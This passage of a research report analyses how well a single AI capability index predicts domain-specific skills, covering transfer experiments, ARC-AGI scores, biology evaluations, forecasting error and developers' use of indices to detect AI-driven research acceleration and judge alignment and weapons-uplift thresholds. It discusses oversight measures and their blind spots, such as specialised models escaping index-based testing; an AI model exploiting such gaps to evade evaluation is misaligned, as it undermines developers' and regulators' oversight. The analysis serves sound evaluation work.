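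A controlled experiment shows that training a model further in one language can also change its other abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained several existing models further on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. To check for side effects, they wrote a test that doesn't depend on any particular language. The model sees a few examples, such as lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and has to work out the rule.

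| Model and training text | Basque tests | Rule-finding test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| After Basque only | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| After Basque with 20% English | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| After Basque only | 54.8 | 41.2 |
| After Basque with 20% English | 55.8 | 42.0 |

Trained on Basque alone, Llama 2 became almost as good at predicting Basque text as it did with the mixture, but it lost half its score on the rule-finding test and gained little on Basque exams. The same training raised the newer Llama 3.1's Basque score by 12 points with no losses. The side effects of training on a language therefore depend at least partly on the model.

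Training a model on more text in a language also doesn't guarantee that it will understand the language better. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (Ahuja and Blevins, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on one language family at a time. The models became much better at predicting text in those languages, but reading comprehension stayed at about 70%. Training one model on 32 languages from all five families lowered it to about 60%. Restoring six of that model's middle layers to their original values raised reading comprehension by 5.9 points but made translation worse. The two skills therefore depend on partly different layers, which is some evidence against a single ability behind all language scores.

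Gains from reinforcement learning carry over much further between languages. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models on logic, arithmetic and similar tasks, using one of 11 languages at a time. Training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points on average and English scores by 20.4. Training in English raised Swahili scores by 17.3 points, more than half the gain from training in Swahili. Training in Spanish raised French scores by only one point less than training in French, which raised them by 25.6. The part of the gain that required training in the language itself was largest for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

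These averages include some large losses. Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained lost 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics in the language they trained on. Training with English prompts mostly prevented this. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some individual losses may be due to chance, but the pattern across three model sizes is unlikely to be.

### Tuning one visual skill

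Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment within vision in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026). They took the 3, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that accepts images, and trained a small set of added weights on one of 13 perception tasks at a time. The tasks include counting objects, judging which of two points is nearer, reassembling a jigsaw and spotting faked photographs. They then tested each tuned model on all 13 tasks and repeated everything with four random seeds.

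They measured transfer as the share of the remaining gap that training closes:

transfer = (score after − score before) / (ceiling − score before).

With a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, and so does a rise from 90% to 92.5%. But a fall from 90% to 80% counts as −1, so the measure magnifies losses on tasks that a model already does well.

Helpful transfer grew with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model, nine of the 13 tasks formed a group in which training on any one task improved performance on each of the other eight. In the smaller models, the largest such group had three or four tasks. Harmful transfer showed no consistent trend with size. The 32-billion-parameter model also had a group of four tasks that all hurt one another: spotting fakes, combining several views of a scene, locating objects and matching corresponding parts of two objects.

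Training on other tasks can raise a model's score on a visual task more than training on that task does. Sachdeva and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version on data from the tasks that had helped a target task most, leaving out the target's own data. This mixture beat training on the target for two of four targets, jigsaws and object location. The researchers call the result preliminary.

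All the tasks use multiple-choice questions, so some of the improvement from one task to another may come from practice with the format, which had a major influence on transfer in a 2024 study by Tiong and colleagues. Sachdeva and colleagues tested only perception tasks and a few video tasks, so their experiment shows that many visual skills improve together, but not whether they improve independently of language, mathematics or general capability. Testing the same tuned models on GPQA and a coding benchmark would have answered that.

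### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

None of these experiments used a frontier model, and the largest models had 32 billion parameters. Some of the effects change with model size, so they can't simply be extrapolated to larger models.

Removing a subject became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Damage to other skills also seems to shrink as models grow. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), larger versions of the same models lost less on language pairs that the fine-tuning left out. But the losses grew with the amount of fine-tuning data, from almost none at 12,000 sentences per pair to severe at 1.2 million. If both trends continue at larger scales, a frontier developer could shape one domain with less harm to the rest than these experiments suggest, provided it uses little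 fine-tuning data.

The effect of leaving text out may also change with scale. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, for a given pool of text, using no filter works best when there is enough compute. Subject filters have a different purpose, which is to lower a score. But a filter that discards 8% of documents also discards useful text, and a developer short of data may notice a loss in general capability that did not show up at 6.9 billion parameters.

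The reinforcement learning results are the hardest to extrapolate to frontier models. Most of these experiments started from models with little or no post-training, which had the most to gain from learning how to lay out an argument and finish an answer. Frontier models have already had that training in many subjects. Dobler and colleagues found that, on easy mathematics, the three base versions of Qwen3 gained 50 to 61 points, while the three versions that had already been post-trained gained 4 points or less. The broad gains from training on one subject may therefore be mostly a one-time effect, and later gains may be more specific to the subject trained.

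Developers have run at least some of these experiments at full scale. O'Brien and colleagues note that several have mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none said precisely what they removed or how they measured the result. Scores for a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same large model would show how much biology scores can change independently of other domains in frontier models.

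## Do the domains progress at different speeds?

Training experiments show that developers can change performance in one domain separately from the others, at least in small models. To find out whether domains progress at different speeds, analysts have to track the residuals across successive model releases.

### How to test for a separate trend

Fitting a straight line through the leading models' residuals in a domain against release date shows whether the domain is progressing faster or slower than the general index. If the line is flat, the domain keeps a constant distance from the index. An upward slope means that the domain is catching up or pulling ahead, and a downward slope means that it is falling behind.

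These residuals are best measured in index points. Each one is the index at which the benchmark's curve predicts the model's domain score, minus the model's actual index.

The next table shows two invented domains and four invented models released six months apart. The models' index rises by 16 points a year, close to the pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130, June 2024) to GPT-5 (150, August 2025). Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.

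| Model | Month | Index | Predicted score | Domain 1: score | Domain 1: residual | Domain 2: score | Domain 2: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 140 | 27% | 10% | −12 | 21% | −3 |
| B | 6 | 148 | 45% | 25% | −9 | 35% | −4 |
| C | 12 | 156 | 65% | 55% | −4 | 43% | −9 |
| D | 18 | 164 | 80% | 75% | −3 | 55% | −12 |

Model A scores 10% in the first domain, which is what a model with an index of 128 would score. Its actual index is 140, so its residual is 128 − 140 = −12. The line fitted to the residuals rises by 6.4 points a year in the first domain and falls by 6.4 in the second. Scores in the second domain improve with every model, from 21% to 55%, but the domain's lag grows from about two months of general progress to nine.

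Pooling the four models would hide all of this, because the average residual is −7 in both domains. Both domains also rank the models in the same order as the index. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its index, but a gap can widen even when the rank correlation is perfect.

Percentages can also make a constant lag appear to change. A domain that stayed exactly 7 index points behind would trail its predicted scores by 12, 16, 17 and then 13 percentage points, so it would seem to fall further behind and then recover.

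A line through four points is weak evidence unless the points lie very close to it. The slope has to be at least 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. Here the ratio is 6 because the invented scores have little noise. With a more typical noise of 10 percentage points, or about 4 index points near the middle of this curve, the standard error would be 3.6 points a year, and the test would miss a real drift of 6.4 points a year. A dozen models over the same 18 months would reduce the standard error to about 2.5, just low enough to detect that drift.

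Analysts also need to leave the domain's own benchmarks out of the index, because a lagging domain would otherwise lower the index and hide part of its own lag. They should pick the models by general capability, because if they pick the best model in each domain, the lines for biology and vision will run through different models.

### Is the general factor weakening?

If scores in different domains were becoming less closely related, a single number would explain less and less of the difference between models from the same period. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for this decline in scores from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The table shows how much of the variance in four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) the first principal component explains.

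| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as specialisation. In the second period, developers were all scaling up the same approach. They then diverged, adding long chains of reasoning, code tools and architectures that use only part of the model for each input.

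Four models are too few to support this. Krakauer shuffled the columns of scores 10,000 times to see what unrelated tests would produce. With seven models and four tests, the first component reached 64% or more in 5% of shuffles, and it would do so more often with four models. The 64% is therefore compatible with anything from a strong general factor to none.

A smaller fall has better support. When GPQA Diamond is added as a fifth benchmark, the share drops from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. The shuffling test did not detect a second dimension in either period. Specialisation is one possible cause, but the share would also fall if models became more alike in general capability or if scores on some tests neared the maximum.

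When Krakauer added models one by one to a single growing pool, the first component's share of the variance across the four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout. The wide differences between old and new models hid any recent divergence.

Krakauer also fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, subtracted it, and analysed what was left. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K and 72% in GPQA Diamond. Removing the trends from all the benchmarks reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% across the 19 models with complete scores. This analysis resembles the residual-trend test but can't replace it, because it subtracts the trends that the test compares. A domain advancing at half the general pace would look normal once its slower trend was removed.

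The fitted lines rise by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. Leading models were already close to 94% on MMLU, where Krakauer's growth curve levels off, so the difference in slopes doesn't show that mathematics advanced nearly four times as fast as general knowledge. The five benchmarks include only one science test and no tests of languages or vision, so they can't show whether any of those domains has its own trend.

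### Forecast dates on four axes

The four-axis version of the capability index comes with forecasts of when AI models will pass various groups of people. The forecasts extend the trend of the record-setting models on each axis over the past year and a half, leaving out the axis for older question-answering tests. The table gives separate forecasts for the six runs that reached one solution and the four that reached another.

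| Axis | Position on 1 September 2026, six runs | Forecast, six runs | The other four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group (probability 0.85 to 0.95) | Already passed | Almost the same |
| Agentic capabilities | About level with skilled generalists | Passes committees of experts by mid-2027 | Passes every human group soon |
| Fluid intelligence | Above average adults, below experts | Reaches experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average adults |

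These dates are much more uncertain than they look. The 95% intervals for the six runs extend as late as 2035, and choosing the other solution moves the dates by a few months to years.

Different crossing dates don't imply different speeds, because the date also depends on how high the human level is. Every model since 2023 is above the human groups on the science axis, largely because the science tests reward recall across many fields, which no individual person has. The two solutions agree about the frontier models, but the four runs place people on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis, which is enough to make the crossings earlier.

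The domains' speeds can't be compared because the axes have no common unit for measuring the frontier's slope. The builders report that progress shows no sign of slowing on the axes they forecast and may be accelerating on the agentic one. If progress sped up there while the other axes held steady, that would be evidence of a separate trend, but the human groups on the agentic axis are based on a handful of measurements and its forecasts are the least certain.

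### Abstract puzzles, from 3% to 95.8%

Abstract visual puzzles show how quickly an apparent lag can close. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people from the general public solved every task without training. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites slow progress on such puzzles as evidence against human-level AI arriving very soon.

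ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The table also covers ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It is a set of small games with no stated rules or goals, and its scores measure how efficiently a model completes them compared with people.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
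|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | | 0.51% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |

The last figure for ARC-AGI-3 is GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100%, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) relays this result from ARC Prize.

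The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months may have needed little more than ordinary progress. On a steep benchmark, steady general progress produces a long period near zero and then a sudden rise. The original ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 on the capability index, and if ARC-AGI-2 has the same slope, the rise would take about 31 index points. At the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, about 17 points a year, the index would have risen by 27 points between o3's release in April 2025 and November 2026.

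Ordinary progress is a less complete explanation for the gain on ARC-AGI-3. By the same calculation, going from 0.51% to 70.3% would take about 29 index points, but at the earlier pace the index would have risen by only 11 in eight months. The comparison is rough, because the slope of ARC-AGI-3 may be steeper and general progress may have sped up in 2026.

Only the leading developers closed the gap. In October 2026, Reflection AI's Beam scored 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, less than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored almost a year earlier, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%. Beam had scored more than twice the experts' average on text-only virology questions, so its low ARC-AGI-2 score could reflect a lag specific to puzzles. It could also reflect lower general capability that the virology test doesn't detect.

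### Did developers target the puzzles?

Deliberate effort can raise these scores. ARC Prize runs an annual contest for systems that work offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Four teams passed 85%. Contestants built these systems for one kind of puzzle and came within five points of the best general-purpose model, although the contest uses a different hidden set of tasks.

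It is harder to tell whether the large developers did the same. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation reports leading scores only on task sets it keeps wholly or partly private. High scores are therefore unlikely to come from memorised answers, but a developer could still train on thousands of similar puzzles. François Chollet, who devised the tests, had expected frontier models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how explicitly developers targeted it. It took about six months with adapted setups. The best ARC-AGI-2 scores from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are within two points of each other, which would happen if all three had targeted the puzzles or if none had.

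For ARC-AGI-3, the test setup explains much of the apparent lag. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted one.

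The gap was already partly an artefact in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports on the same two features in GPT-5.6. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further without changing the model's weights. Their software makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games with this software, compared with 13.33% without it. That result is somewhat flattering, because they reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. Anyone can also study the public games in advance.

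A trend line through ARC-AGI-3 scores has to use one setup throughout. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, less than two months apart. When both models use the standard setup, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. The other 37 points would appear in the residuals as a sudden gain in abstract reasoning, although they came from letting the model retain its earlier reasoning.

### Biology and chemistry since 2022

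The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked their performance in chemistry and biology for longer than most evaluators. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. It includes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in each subject, and compares the models with people with doctorates or equivalent experience.

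In biology, models scored about 40% below the experts' average of 38% in 2022. They passed the experts at the start of 2024 and were about 60% above them in 2025, so their scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%. AISI describes chemistry as quickly catching up.

Some of chemistry's lag comes from the choice of baseline. The chemistry experts averaged 48% and the biologists 38%. A model that answered 55% of the questions in each set correctly would score 45% higher than the experts in biology but only 15% higher in chemistry. On a chart of scores relative to experts, biology would look far ahead even though the raw scores were identical.

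In AISI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting, a model first beat the experts on text questions in mid-2024 and on questions with photographs, such as bacterial colonies in a dish, in mid-2025. The year's delay fits the idea that visual skills trail knowledge. But the experts averaged 64% on one of the three image tasks and only about 40% on the text questions, so models needed a higher score to beat them on that image task. Showing whether the delay is shrinking would also take a second milestone for each kind of question.

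AISI's charts track the best score so far, so the leading model in biology may not be the leading model in chemistry. The charts also don't compare the scores with a general index, and biology scores would be expected to rise if models were improving at everything. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about a dashboard of biology tests, reports that scores are rising on every test and that many tests are nearly saturated.

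Saturation makes the residual-trend test unreliable. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows models approaching perfect scores on most biology benchmarks, after being mostly below experts in early 2023. Near a perfect score, small differences in accuracy produce large residuals. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 96% instead of a predicted 98% appears to be 7 index points behind. A few wrong answer keys could therefore make biology seem to fall behind just as models master it. The difficult questions, where Ellison and colleagues found the recent gains, are a better basis for a trend.

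Changes in refusal rates can also look like a trend. Suppose a developer adds a biology filter between two releases and the new model refuses 35% of the questions, as GPT-5.4 did on one of SecureBio's pathogen tests. If it would otherwise have scored 60%, it scores 39%. On the same benchmark, that is a drop of 8.5 index points, or about half a year of progress, with no loss of knowledge.

SecureBio's dashboard is probably the best material for a proper test. It covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures, and SecureBio runs every model with identical configurations. However, its biology index and the general index each have their own arbitrary zero point and unit, so a gain of 15 points a year on one is not comparable with the same gain on the other. Analysts could avoid this problem by comparing each model's biology scores with the curve that the general index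 predicts.

### Language gaps over time

In the scores that Azime and colleagues compiled for low-resource languages, the gap between English and African languages shrank from 37 points for Gemma 2 27B to 27 points for Gemma 3 27B, which Google released about nine months later. English scores stayed almost the same, so general progress as measured in English can't explain the improvement.

Two models from one developer aren't enough to show a trend across the field, though. Google may have added more multilingual text for Gemma 3, and later models may not repeat the gain. GPT-4.1 and Google's own Gemini 2.0 Flash already had much smaller gaps, so Gemma was partly catching up.

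A longer series would require asking successive models the same questions in the same way, in English and in each language. INCLUDE-2.0 has the questions in both forms. Running its older and newer models from each developer on both would give a residual for every release and language, so trends could be plotted separately for languages such as Yoruba and Telugu. This would not yet work for languages such as Oromo, where the models score no better than guessing.

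## What does a single index hide from forecasters and risk assessors?

Forecasters want to know when AI models will be able to do a particular task, and risk assessors want to know whether a model can already do a dangerous one. Both groups have to infer a specific ability from a capability index, which is a single general number, and the residual measures how far off their estimates are likely to be.

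### How wrong can a forecast for one domain be?

The index works best for tasks like those that went into it, such as the software tasks behind METR's time horizons. It predicted those time horizons with an R² of 0.85, better than either GPQA Diamond or SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified was less accurate than guessing the average. However, the check used only about ten models, so the true R² could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.95.

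Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the index. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that pace would put models at tasks about 17 weeks long by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterwards.

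A forecast for one domain must also allow for that domain's residual. Ho and colleagues measured the typical residual by ten-fold cross-validation, predicting each tenth of the data from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction misses by about 10 percentage points (√0.0098 ≈ 0.099).

Suppose that in August 2025, when GPT-5 stood at 2.65, a forecaster wanted to predict the best score a year later on a visual benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 2. If the trend holds, the frontier will be at 3.2 by then, so the predicted score is 50%. The next table gives the 95% ranges for such forecasts, in percentage points. Each row assumes a benchmark with a predicted score of 50% at that date.

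| Years ahead | Uncertainty about the trend | Residual | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6 | ±19 | ±20 |
| 2 | ±11 | ±19 | ±22 |
| 3 | ±17 | ±19 | ±25 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in a one-year forecast comes from the residual, so a better estimate of the general trend would barely reduce it. The lower end of the range, about 31%, is the score the curve predicts for a frontier model nine months older, and the upper end, 69%, is the score it predicts for one nine months newer. A forecaster who uses the general trend to predict when a domain will reach a given score should therefore allow for an error of about nine months either way.

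Even this range is probably too narrow for a test of Swahili or vision, because the benchmarks behind the 10-point figure lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Cross-validation is also easier than forecasting, since the fit already includes other scores for the same model. The ranges are also based on a constant pace of progress. If the pace doubled for a year, the frontier would end 0.55 units higher, five times the one-year uncertainty in the trend's interval.

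Part of the residual is predictable. Claude models have tended to do better on coding and worse on GeoBench than the index predicts, so a forecaster who expects a Claude model to lead next year can adjust the forecast for each domain. The adjustment would make the forecast worse if another company took the lead.

Cybersecurity is a real example of a domain that ran ahead of its trend. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a separate index for them. It mainly tracks how well models write exploits, programs that take advantage of a known software flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts this model about seven months ahead of the cybersecurity trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5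 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equal, partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests and some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

Much of the seven months may not be specific to cybersecurity. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of general progress. That leaves only about two months that general capability doesn't explain, though the comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks. The interval on the seven months also includes zero.

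A forecaster could follow the domain's own trend instead, but such trends rest on less data and can change quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over one year, time horizons would grow to 2.8 times their starting length at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second.

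### Would the index show a speed-up?

Forecasters also watch the index for changes in the pace of progress, especially any caused by AI systems helping to develop their successors. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon the index would show such a change. They generated models and benchmarks over ten years, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and made some or all of the models improve faster from 2027. They then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models and counted a speed-up if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

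When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up had little effect on detection time.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real speed-up. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag cases for closer study.

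These simulations changed how fast models improved across all domains. A speed-up in a single domain would be much harder to detect, because the index averages it with everything else. If biology made up a tenth of the index's weight and started improving twice as fast, the index would rise only about 10% faster, and a test designed to detect a doubling would miss it.

On real data, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below their twofold threshold for counting a change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that this bend came only from OpenAI's models. On this account, Anthropic's models kept their old pace through 2024 and had a similar twofold speed-up in late 2025, so the pooled frontier hid which developer had changed.

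The cause of Anthropic's later speed-up is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the company's progress on its own version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the difference. nostalgebraist asks why it should not be the same speed-up that large-scale reinforcement learning gave OpenAI in 2024, arriving later at Anthropic.

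An index can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same bend. The size of the bend also depends on how analysts draw the lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that a one-off jump with Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

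### How do developers use indices in safety decisions?

Anthropic started tracking its version of the index, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published alongside the model. It uses the index to look for signs that AI is doubling the pace of progress, a threshold in its safety policy. The index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its slope from the bend in the trend up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier slope, depending on which of three earlier models was taken as the bend.

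That result did not decide the matter. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold mainly because, in everyday use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Based on interviews, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify had come from human research. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, since research also needs computing power.

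Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which widened the error bars. Both problems also affect residuals, because analysts calculate them from the index.

By November 2026 the overall pace of progress mattered more. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for investors, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, placed that model below the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

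Companies have also discussed using a single number to slow development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so a limit on loss would miss a developer who used reinforcement learning to improve a model in one domain, as FutureHouse did in chemistry with ether0.

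General capability can also enter a safety decision without a formal index. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues partly that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). Anthropic also looked for new concerning behaviour and found none. The comparison is reasonable if alignment risk rises with general capability. It would fail for a model that was weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous skill.

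Anthropic relies on domain evidence for biology. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 assesses a model against these thresholds separately from its effect on AI research.

To assess Mythos 5.2 against CB-2, Anthropic had teams of experts work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. In the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would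 have counted as reaching it and doubts that the exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

An exercise like this measures something much closer to the risk than an index does, but it doesn't isolate skill in biology. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging how novel an idea was. Literature review and computational analysis are general research skills, so much of the gain from 8.4 to 15 days could have come from general progress.

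An index is most likely to mislead risk assessors about specialised models, which may score low on it. ether0, for example, became strong in chemistry while losing much of its general ability. A regulator who tested only models above a certain index value would miss such a model. A narrow model may also lack the four benchmark results that Epoch AI requires to calculate an index value.

### Do high scores mean practical help?

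Replacing the general index with a biology score only partly solves the problem, because a biology score is also a proxy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Yet OpenAI's o3, a model of that generation released in April 2025, had already scored about twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

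The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. If the two groups were equal in size and half of the unaided novices succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 16 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Later models are also much stronger. But a model that answers experts' questions well doesn't necessarily make a beginner competent, because the beginner must notice what went wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand. Written tests measure none of these skills, alone or combined in an index.

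### The case for one number

A single index avoids several problems of more detailed measures. Many domain scores are too noisy to beat the total score on Haberman's test, and MMLU's biology and virology scores mostly repeat what a general score already contains. A risk assessor who replaced the index with a short biology test would often know less about the model's biology ability than the index had shown.

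An index also outlasts any single benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, which requires comparing models from different years. No benchmark covers all the models, and benchmarks saturate and drop out of use, so the paper estimates one capability number per model from all the scores together. Attempts to give each benchmark its own noise level failed on those with few scores because the estimated noise shrank towards zero, which would imply that the least-tested benchmarks are the most precise. Anyone publishing residuals for a thinly tested domain will face the same problem.

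The general trend also does not depend much on which benchmarks analysts include. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

If developers train specifically for well-known tests, their models should score higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish than on other benchmarks. Models did score higher on the published ones, but by only 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. Targeting individual benchmarks therefore seems to have distorted the index only slightly, though Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do it more than others. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the commercial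 ones.

### Does the scale have real units?

Even if a single index ranks models correctly, the distances between them may not mean anything. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of models on an index depends largely on the curve analysts choose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, Epoch AI's S-shaped curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves can fit benchmark scores equally well but would space the models differently.

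Benchmark writers also complicate the picture by aiming at what current models can almost do. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, scores on each new test would still climb quickly, and progress could look steady. We can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress in the fitted curves only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

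The essay also argues that the capability index and METR's time horizons show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. The index rises in a roughly straight line and the time horizons rise exponentially, so whether a forecaster projects "steady" or "explosive" progress depends partly on the choice of axis. Both measures show the 2024 speed-up, but this may be a single measurement effect, because benchmark writers and METR responded to the same models.

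Expressing residuals in months rather than index points avoids part of this problem. Finding that a model's visual ability is nine months behind requires knowing only which earlier frontier model would be expected to get the same visual score and when that model came out. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the number of index points between the two models but not the number of months.

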